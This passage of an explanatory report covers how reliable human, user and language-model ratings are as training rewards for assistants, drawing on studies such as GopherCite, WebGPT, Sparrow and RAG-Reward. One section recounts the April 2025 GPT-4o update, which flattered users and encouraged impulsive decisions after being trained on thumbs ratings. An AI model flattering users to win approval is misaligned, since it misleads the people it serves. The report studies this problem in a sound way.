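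The share of acceptable replies correlated reasonably well with the annotators' overall ratings, but not with the real users' ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that annotators could reread the conversation, while users had only heard it and could forget parts. The same annotator also labeled the replies and rated the whole conversation, which would itself make the labels and the rating agree more closely. Still, a developer who rewards an assistant for each acceptable reply should not assume that users will rate the whole conversation higher.

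### Good answers that did not help

A randomised study of medical advice shows how far an assistant's answers can differ from what users take away. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with everyday symptoms. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

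The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Command R+ searched the web before answering, so its results are directly relevant to retrieval-based assistants. Each group supplied 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the chatbots alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the chatbots. The chatbots alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while no group using them exceeded 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

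Web search did not close the gap between how well the model did alone and how well people did when using it. Command R+ named a relevant condition in 90.8% of cases when given the whole scenario and in 73.2% of its conversations with participants, the highest rate of the three models in conversation. But its users named about 0.4 relevant conditions per response, compared with about 0.6 in the control group.

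Participants did not always tell the chatbots everything they needed to know. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. Participants also failed to use some of the information the chatbots gave them. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than the chatbots at identifying the correct ones.

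A static rating would miss both problems. A doctor reading Command R+'s answer to the full scenario would usually find a relevant condition in it. If the doctor read a transcript instead, the answers might seem sensible given what the participant had typed, and the doctor wouldn't know that the participant had left out a vital symptom. The participant's own rating would also be unreliable, because a person who settled on the wrong condition had no way of knowing it.

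Simulated users did not solve this. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and how hard a scenario was for them was unrelated to how hard it was for people. They also varied far less than people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. These results are also a reason for caution about *PersonaCUABench*, whose insider's ratings came from a model playing the user.

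The participants acted out scenarios instead of worrying about their own health, and all three chatbots date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues also found that scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots, so a developer could not conclude from higher exam scores that users were getting more help.

### User feedback as a reward

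Most users give no feedback, although training on it seems sensible if only they know what they needed. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) analysed 70,450 customer support conversations from a fundraising platform. Users had rated 5.55% of them, and only 2.2% had a written remark.

A low response rate would do little harm if the people who responded were typical. Suppose an assistant fails in 20% of conversations, and 12% of the users it fails leave a rating, compared with 4% of the rest. About 5.6% of all conversations then have a rating, and 43% of the rated ones are failures. Now suppose 2% of the users it fails leave a rating and 6.5% of the rest do, perhaps because disappointed users close the window. The response rate is again 5.6%, but only 7% of the rated conversations are failures. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which case is closer to the truth, even with ten times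 as many users.

Self-selection can also skew a reward model's scores for particular kinds of answer. If people satisfied with a short, correct answer leave without rating it, while people who like a long answer rate it, the model's training data on short answers will be mostly complaints.

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues paid people to give feedback on every chatbot reply. The chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, searched the internet before answering, so the experiment is close to the training of a retrieval-based assistant. Crowd workers first proposed 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. Other workers then picked a task and tried to complete it with a chatbot.

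After each reply, the worker marked it as satisfactory or not. If it was unsatisfactory, they explained why and classified the fault as a poor search query, poor use of the results or something else. They then supplied a better query, picked out the relevant passage or wrote a better reply, and the conversation continued from the corrected version. At the end, they rated the chatbot out of 5.

The researchers trained a reward model on the yes/no labels and used it to choose the best of several candidate replies. They also fed the labels to a method called DIRECTOR, which trains the chatbot to estimate, as it writes each word, whether the result is heading towards a reply that users would reject. A further version learned from the corrected queries and passages. New conversations with workers gave these results:

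| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2: good replies | BlenderBot 2: final rating | SeeKeR: good replies | SeeKeR: final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Yes/no labels, reward model picks a reply | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Yes/no labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Corrected queries and passages | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Both, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

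Users judged the replies to be better when the chatbot learned from their yes/no labels, but their final ratings hardly changed unless it also learned from corrections. This fits the finding from Amazon's voice assistant that the average quality of the replies is a poor predictor of how users rate a conversation. Corrections also show which part of a retrieval system to fix, whereas a thumbs down could refer to the search, the choice of passage or the writing.

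Xu and colleagues had three outsiders read each conversation, and a majority judged the task complete in 90.4% of cases. The outsiders were reading conversations that the users had repaired as they went along, so this result does not show that outsiders and users agreed. The users were also not typical. The researchers note that unpaid users might give up if an assistant asked for so much feedback, and that some might deliberately teach it falsehoods.

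Developers can also look for feedback in what users type next, such as "no, I meant the 2019 edition". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected such reactions from two large sets of chatbot conversations. On MTBench, a set of short test questions written by people, a model improved more when it learned what the user had objected to, and not only that the user had objected. The extra detail did not help on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

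*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports more encouraging results from training on users' written reactions together with their earlier conversations. Its method clearly improved on strong alternatives in the paper's tests of results for individual users. The two findings may be compatible, because a complaint reveals what one person wanted, which should help a model serve that person more than it helps with standard test questions. However, the experiments used a fixed set of past conversations, so they do not show what would happen if an assistant kept learning from people reacting to its latest version.

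### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a problem with user feedback in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

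According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

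Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, but later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, the same signal that the update had added to the reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a test that counts approval. The experts took no part in the users' conversations, but they compared the model's behaviour with a written standard, so they could object to something that users enjoyed.

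The episode does not prove that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It still considered thumbs ratings often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. It did not report specifically on answers with citations. But a retrieval-based assistant trained on thumbs ratings has a similar problem, because users who believe a false claim may give a thumbs down to an answer that corrects it, even when they can check the cited page.

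### Reliability with one rater per conversation

To calculate agreement, researchers need at least two ratings of the same item, and a user's conversation has only one. They can therefore measure the total variance of users' ratings, but not how much of it is random error. If the total variance is 1, the true scores might account for 0.9 and error for 0.1, or the reverse, and the ratings would look the same. Adding a second user would not solve this, because that person would have a different need, phrase it differently and get different replies, and so would be rating a different conversation.

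Outsiders who read the same transcripts can provide a lower limit. Spearman's formula for attenuation implies that the squared correlation between two sets of ratings cannot exceed the product of their reliabilities, as long as their errors are unrelated. So if outsiders' ratings have a reliability of $\rho_o$ and a correlation of $r$ with users' ratings, the reliability of the users' ratings is at least

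$$\rho_u \ge \frac{r^2}{\rho_o}.$$

For the empathetic chatbots, GPT-4's correlation of 0.58 with users implies that one user's rating had a reliability of at least about 0.34, even if GPT-4 was perfectly consistent. The human outsiders' figures give a similar minimum of $0.32^2/0.27$, or about 0.38. These are rough estimates from rank correlations, but they indicate that one user's rating was considerably more reliable than one outsider's, whose reliability was 0.11. A low correlation is less informative, because it could mean that users rate carelessly or that they know things the transcript does not show.

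Researchers can instead estimate an upper limit on random error by giving several people the same task. Bean and colleagues had about 60 responses for each combination of chatbot and scenario. If participants in such a study rated the chatbot, the spread of ratings within each combination would include both random error and real differences in how well the conversations went, so the error could not be larger than the spread. But people with assigned tasks may care less about the answer than people with real needs, so the limit might not hold for ordinary users.

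Developers can also compare different signals from one user, such as the final rating, the tone of the next message, and whether the user abandoned the conversation. Ghazarian and colleagues trained models to predict signals like these. Predictions from the best of several versions had a correlation of 0.36 with users' ratings, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Asking the user to rate the conversation again a few days later would test consistency more directly, although the user may have learned by then that the advice was wrong.

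Averages are easier to check than individual ratings. A developer can split the users of each version of an assistant into two random groups and see whether both groups rank the versions in the same order. Smith and colleagues ran a similar check by dividing their data into successive batches. Users' end-of-conversation scores varied more between batches than choices between two replies did. Such a check can show that one version reliably scores higher on average. But the reward model has to learn from single conversations, and a stable average does not show how much of any one rating is noise.

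## Ways to make ratings reliable enough for training

A reward model learns from individual ratings, and developers can reduce the error in those ratings to some extent. They can choose raters more carefully, ask them easier questions, combine several people's ratings, or use a language model or a simple program for some of the work. Some of these methods raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

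### Screening raters

Menick and colleagues tested people before letting them rate GopherCite's answers for training. They recruited people in the UK through a crowdsourcing platform, all with a degree and English as their first language. The researchers rated 20 comparisons, then had 100 recruits rate the same ones. To pass, a recruit had to match the researchers on at least 85% of judgements about whether an answer was plausible, whether it was supported by its evidence and which answer was better, with ties excluded. Only 24 passed, and three more rounds brought the pool to 113. All the ratings used in training came from this pool.

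The first round took about 2,000 ratings to find 24 people, or about 83 for each person admitted. That is worthwhile if they stay for a long project, but 20 comparisons make a rough test. Someone who would agree with the researchers on 75% of preferences in the long run has about a 23% chance of matching at least 17 out of 20, while someone who would agree on 90% has about a 13% chance of failing. The separate requirements for plausibility and support made lucky passes rarer, but also made good raters more likely to fail.

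Screening raters by how often they agree with the researchers may simply select people who share the researchers' taste. GopherCite's raters were told to prefer an answer that was plausible and supported over one that was not. If both answers met that standard, raters chose for themselves, with some encouragement to favour helpful, natural answers and shorter evidence. A recruit who liked long quotations could therefore have failed the screening despite correctly judging which answers were supported. The researchers also used their own ratings to decide when to stop training the reward model, so their taste could influence the model at that stage too.

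Ratings from outsiders suggest that the reward model learned more than its original raters' taste. For questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", Menick and colleagues recruited new raters who had not gone through the screening. They found 36% of answers both plausible and supported when the model wrote one answer, and 58% when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same model. These raters were not fully independent, because they had practised on four examples that came with the researchers' answers. Their overall preferences are weaker evidence. They preferred the best-of-64 answers to popular Reddit answers 42% of the time, compared with 36% for answers from a version never trained on ratings, but with 121 questions that gap could be due to chance.

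A developer could reduce the problem by screening raters only with questions that have a checkable answer, such as whether a quotation supports a claim. People with different preferences could then pass the same test.

### Asking narrower questions

Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules (alpha 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) than about harm in general (alpha 0.37, interval 0.29 to 0.46), and the intervals do not overlap. Glaese and colleagues compared the two using 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make the assistant misbehave. They counted a conversation as a violation if the assistant broke any specific rule about harm, so that the specific rules, like the general one, produced a single yes or no.

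The researchers also trained two classifiers to detect violations. One received the text of a rule and predicted whether a conversation broke it, while the other predicted only whether the conversation broke any rule. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the first classifier scored the conversation with the violation higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the second. Even with half the training data, the first reached 81%. Both classifiers learned from the same ratings of specific rules, so the first did better because it was told which rule to apply, not because of the higher agreement between raters.

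Narrow questions take more of raters' time. Sparrow's researchers asked each rater about no more than five rules per conversation to avoid tiring them. At that rate, checking a conversation against all 23 rules would take five people. In ordinary data collection, a person tried to make Sparrow break one rule and then judged only that rule.

The experiment covered only harm, so it does not show how much narrower questions would help when rating correctness or helpfulness. But a similar approach seems promising for answers with citations. Two raters who disagree about whether an answer is "well supported" may still agree about whether the second cited page gives the date in the third sentence. GopherCite's rule that raters should prefer supported answers also removed one source of disagreement, because raters could not decide that a fluent style made up for missing evidence.

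### Leaving out what raters cannot agree on

A developer can also exclude the qualities that people rate least reliably from the reward, as Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) did in *TherapyGym*. They trained chatbots to provide cognitive behavioural therapy, a task without document retrieval. Two licensed therapists scored 116 simulated sessions, about 23 of them scored by both, on 11 skills from 0 to 6. Alpha ranged from 0.23 for guided discovery (using questions to help a patient reach a conclusion) to 0.72 for pacing. The researchers excluded guided discovery and the application of therapy techniques, the two skills with an alpha of 0.35 or less.

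This cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. It excluded "application of techniques", with an alpha of 0.35, but kept "interpersonal effectiveness", with 0.37, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of 23 sessions.

Guided discovery may have been worth keeping. The therapists' scores for it had a rank correlation of 0.54, close to the average for all 11 skills. The therapists seem to have ranked the sessions similarly but disagreed about how high the scores should be. The training method compared sessions with the same simulated patient, so a constant difference in strictness would have cancelled out. Excluding application of techniques is easier to defend, because the therapists did not agree well on the order either.

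A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the remaining nine skills to produce the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, therapists who did not know which version they were reading gave the chatbot an average of 0.15 before training and 0.57 after. In tests with other simulated patients, the chatbot also improved on the two excluded skills. These gains came from the whole training method, so they do not show that leaving out the two skills helped.

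Qualities left out of the reward will not always improve with the rest. Huang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis. The average rate of such behaviour, as measured by the model judge, fell from 38% to 13% after training with the penalty, but was 43% after training without it. Similarly, if a developer dropped helpfulness from a retrieval-based assistant's reward because raters disagreed about it, the assistant might learn to write well-supported but unhelpful answers.

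### Pooling several ratings

The simplest way to combine ratings is a majority vote. When Menick and colleagues evaluated GopherCite, they used three raters per answer from the screened pool. They used six from the wider public because they expected to discard some people's ratings for failing the attention checks. If a vote on whether an answer was plausible and supported was tied, they counted it as a no. They also replaced repeated ratings in the training data with the majority verdict.

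A majority vote gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key. For yes/no labels, it estimates how often each rater accepts a supported answer and how often they accept an unsupported one. The calculation starts with the majority verdicts and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is supported:

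$$P(\text{supported} \mid \text{labels}) \propto p \prod_j P(\text{label}_j \mid \text{supported}),$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are supported. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, and the two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

Suppose 80% of answers are supported. Ana correctly labels 90% of the supported answers and 90% of the unsupported ones. Ben and Cara are lenient: each accepts 95% of the supported answers but also 70% of the unsupported ones. Ana rejects an answer that Ben and Cara accept, so the majority verdict is "supported". The Dawid–Skene calculation compares

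$$0.8 \times 0.10 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.072 \quad\text{with}\quad 0.2 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.088.$$

The first product is for a supported answer and the second for an unsupported one, so the probability that the answer is unsupported is $0.088/(0.072+0.088)$, or 55%. Ana's vote narrowly outweighs the other two because Ben and Cara accept nearly everything. If Ben alone had rejected the answer, the probability that it was unsupported would have been 11%.

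The method needs enough answers with at least three ratings each, and enough ratings from each rater to estimate their error rates. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. When raters share a mistake, the method can do worse than a majority vote because it treats those who agree with one another as accurate.

Dawid–Skene can overrate raters who share a bias, as in the earlier example of raters who count citations. Two such raters agree with each other on 82% of the pairs, but each is right on only 58%. Suppose a third rater reads the sources and always picks the better answer. With enough data, Dawid–Skene would estimate that the counters are right 90% of the time and the careful rater only 60%, because treating the answer with more citations as the correct one best explains the ratings.

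To prevent this, a developer can include some pairs for which experts have established the correct answer, and hold those answers fixed in the calculation. Raters who count citations would then get many of the known pairs wrong, and the method would give their votes less weight. This works only if the known pairs include cases where counting citations gives the wrong answer.

### New questions or more ratings

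Rating the same pair more than once uses money that could pay for ratings of new pairs. Suppose raters are independently wrong 16% of the time, as WebGPT's agreement rate would imply, and a developer can afford 15,000 ratings. A pair whose label is wrong with probability $e$ is worth roughly $(1-2e)^2$ times as much as a pair with a perfect label. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Ratings per pair | Pairs | Labels that are right | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
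|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15,000 | 84% | 6,900 |
| Majority of three | 5,000 | 93% | 3,700 |
| Majority of five | 3,000 | 97% | 2,600 |

For the same number of ratings, rating new pairs once each is worth nearly twice as much as taking the majority of three ratings per pair. In this model, new pairs are the better choice at any error rate, though they are worth only about a third more as ratings approach random guessing. New pairs also expose the reward model to a wider range of questions, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

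The table assumes that new pairs cost nothing to produce. At this error rate, taking the majority of three ratings is better if producing a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as rating it once. WebGPT's pairs probably cost far less than that to produce, because two answers from a language model are cheap compared with ten minutes of a contractor's time. A company with only a few hundred real questions about its own policies may be unable to get more, so it would have more reason to pay for repeat ratings.

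Repeat ratings are also more valuable in a test set, where label errors limit the score that even a perfect reward model can achieve.

A developer also needs some repeat ratings in the training data to measure agreement. Rating one in ten of WebGPT's 16,000 training comparisons a second time would have taken 1,600 more ratings. The agreement rate would then have had a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with more than four for a sample of 100. The developer should choose these comparisons at random, because a sample of disputed ones would make agreement look too low.

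### Correcting ratings with anchors

Anchors, the old answers that raters score again to reveal drift, can also help correct it. Suppose a rater's average score for a set of anchors falls from 3.5 to 3.0 in one month. The developer could add half a point to all the rater's scores from that month, but this would be right only if the rater had become stricter by the same amount on every answer.

Ratings of strong and weak anchors may drift by different amounts. If the strong ones still average 4.5 while the weak ones have fallen from 2.5 to 1.5, adding half a point to every rating would overrate strong answers and leave weak ones too low. A straight line that maps the new averages to the old ones gives a better correction. It leaves a score of 4.5 unchanged and raises 3 to 3.5 and 1.5 to 2.5.

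The correction has an error of its own. If the change in score typically varies by about one point from anchor to anchor, the average change over 25 anchors has a standard error of 0.2. Correcting an apparent drop of 0.1 would then probably add more error than it removed.

Comparisons need no correction for a rater's strictness, because it affects both answers equally. But if the rater's criteria have changed, no numerical adjustment can correct the comparisons. The developer can explain the intended criteria again and pay for new ratings of the affected pairs, or give the affected comparisons less weight in training.

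Once an anchor has been used to explain the criteria, it can't reliably test raters, because they may simply remember the right answer. GopherCite's four practice examples were useful for teaching because they showed raters the researchers' answers and reasons, but they could not have served as hidden checks later. A developer therefore needs separate examples for teaching and for monitoring.

### Using a language model as the rater

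Language models can produce many more ratings than people for the same money. In *RAG-Reward* (2025), Zhang, Song and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to label about 35,000 pairs of answers from three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising news articles. The model compared the answers in each pair on invented information, completeness, length and, for the web questions, citation of sources. It then picked the better answer overall, giving the most weight to invented information and completeness.

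The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, and it matched o3-mini's choices on 84.3% of held-out pairs. They used it to choose the best of 16 answers to each training question, then trained the assistant to imitate the chosen answers. People preferred the new assistant's answers to the original's in 66% of 150 comparisons. For questions about web pages, the task closest to what a retrieval-based assistant does, they preferred the new answers in 62% of 50 comparisons, which could be due to chance.

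Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues made a much smaller dataset in *RAGferee*, a project at Amazon. They collected several language models' answers to questions that came with retrieved documents. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled whether each answer addressed the question and whether the documents supported its facts. The researchers paired answers that passed both checks with answers that failed one. When the documents did not contain the answer, the researchers preferred a response that said so over one that tried to answer anyway.

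Coman and colleagues trained their reward models on only 4,000 of these pairs. The largest model chose the better answer in 75.2% of cases on ContextualJudgeBench, a test of whether models can judge answers against supplied documents. The best general-purpose reward model in their comparison, trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7%. When they trained their largest model without the documents, its score fell to 56.9%, so most of the improvement depended on the documents.

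The largest gains came on questions that the documents could not answer. One general-purpose reward model scored the refusal above the attempted answer in 8% of these cases, compared with 82% for the largest RAGferee model. Human raters may make the same mistake, since the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study penalised refusals more heavily than factual errors. Labels based on a clear rule could therefore correct a common preference for attempted answers over refusals.

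However, Coman and colleagues did not check DeepSeek-V3's labels against human judgements. The same model had also classified the questions, so a single error could have affected the dataset at more than one stage. The researchers also left open whether their reward models would work well for training an assistant.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should contain or avoid, often with points for each item. It helps a model in the same way that Sparrow's rules helped people, because each question is narrower than "which answer is better?" Whoever sets the points, rather than individual raters, also decides the priorities.

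Those decisions can have odd consequences. In *TherapyGym*, each of the nine skills contributed up to one point to the reward, while each kind of unsafe behaviour subtracted 0.1. Failing to respond to a crisis therefore lowered the reward by no more than a drop of 0.6 points on the six-point scale for a single skill. Unsafe behaviour still fell during training, but a developer who prioritised safety would probably have chosen a larger penalty.

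OpenAI says it used rubrics to train deep research, an assistant it released in February 2025 to browse the web and write reports. According to its system card, some training tasks had known correct answers, while more open-ended ones came with rubrics. A language model graded the assistant's responses against the answer or the rubric. People no longer have to compare every pair of reports, but someone still has to write correct reference answers and sensible rubrics. A mistake in a rubric affects every response graded with it, and having the model grade each response several times would not correct that mistake.

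Ordinary programs can check some properties of an answer with almost perfect reliability. During reinforcement learning, Menick and colleagues penalized GopherCite if its quotation did not match the source word for word, if the page title was wrong, or if the claim or quotation was missing. These checks give human raters less to check themselves. But confirming that a quotation is exact does not establish whether it supports the claim.

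GopherCite's developers also built 5,817 of the 33,242 training comparisons from existing human judgements in FEVER, a dataset of claims labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. For example, a program could turn a claim into a question and pair the answers "yes" and "no" with the same quotation. The FEVER label determined which answer should be preferred. When the researchers rated 50 of these comparisons themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time. This method can teach a reward model to check evidence with little new rating work, but questions made from isolated claims are less varied than those that users ask.

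### Testing a model grader against people

Developers usually test a model grader by having people rate some of the same answers. Zhang and colleagues gave annotators 100 pairs from each of their three tasks, and the annotators agreed with the grader, o3-mini, 81% of the time. They also asked o3-mini to reconsider 1,000 of its verdicts, and it kept 97.3% of them. Because o3-mini had access to its earlier verdicts, this test does not show how often it would reach the same verdict afresh.

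The meaning of 81% depends on how often people agree with one another. Suppose each pair has one right winner, the two answers win equally often, and the grader and the people make their mistakes independently. If $\kappa_{gp}$ is the chance-corrected agreement between the grader and one person, and $\kappa_{pp}$ the agreement between two people, then the grader's error rate $e_g$ satisfies

$$1-2e_g = \frac{\kappa_{gp}}{\sqrt{\kappa_{pp}}}.$$

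Spearman used the same kind of correction for unreliable scores. With 81% agreement, $\kappa_{gp}$ is 0.62. If two people agreed 90% of the time, the grader would be right on about 85% of pairs. If they agreed only 73% of the time, like WebGPT's contractors, the grader would be right on about 96%. If they agreed 65% of the time, the formula would put the grader's accuracy above 100%, a sign that the assumptions were wrong, perhaps because the grader shared some of the people's mistakes.

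Unreliable human labels also make it hard to tell a good grader from a better one. If people are wrong on 16% of pairs, a grader that is right 90% of the time will match about 77% of their labels, and one that is right 95% of the time will match about 81%. Random variation could easily hide this difference in a test with a few hundred pairs. A grader that is more accurate than the people can even score lower than one that makes the same mistakes they do. In Thakur and colleagues' study of disputed sentences, the second human judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge, so treating the first judge's labels as correct would have underrated the model.

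*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,485 pairs of answers for testing reward models on retrieval tasks. To build it, the researchers had four language models score answers, removed questions on which the models' scores were inconsistent, and selected pairs whose average scores differed by one to two points. Three graduate-level annotators labelled every pair. Their agreement with the models' choices had an average kappa of 0.864, and their agreement with each other had an alpha of 0.828. On the assumptions above, the models' choices would be right about 97% of the time.

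The researchers used language models partly because long documents make it hard for people to give reliable preferences. Yet their annotators agreed very well when they had specific guidelines for each type of question. Selecting the pairs probably helped, since it removed answers on which the four models disagreed. For the same reason, the high kappa does not show how well models and people would agree on an ordinary sample of answers.

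It does not show that the preferences depended on the documents either. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents from *RAG-RewardBench*, four general-purpose reward models lost only about four points of accuracy on average, and still chose the preferred answer 64% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the preferred answers must have been recognisable from their style or from general knowledge. Coman and colleagues had a reason to criticise the benchmark, because their own models had done worse on it than the general-purpose ones, but other researchers can easily repeat the test.

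Removing the documents is a useful way to test any grader without new human ratings. Developers can also take an answer they know is supported, change a date or a name, and see whether the grader's score falls. A grader that misses a changed date is not checking the evidence carefully enough, even if it often agrees with people. Neither test replaces human judgement about what makes an answer useful, and mistakes inserted for a test may be easier to spot than those an assistant makes on its own.
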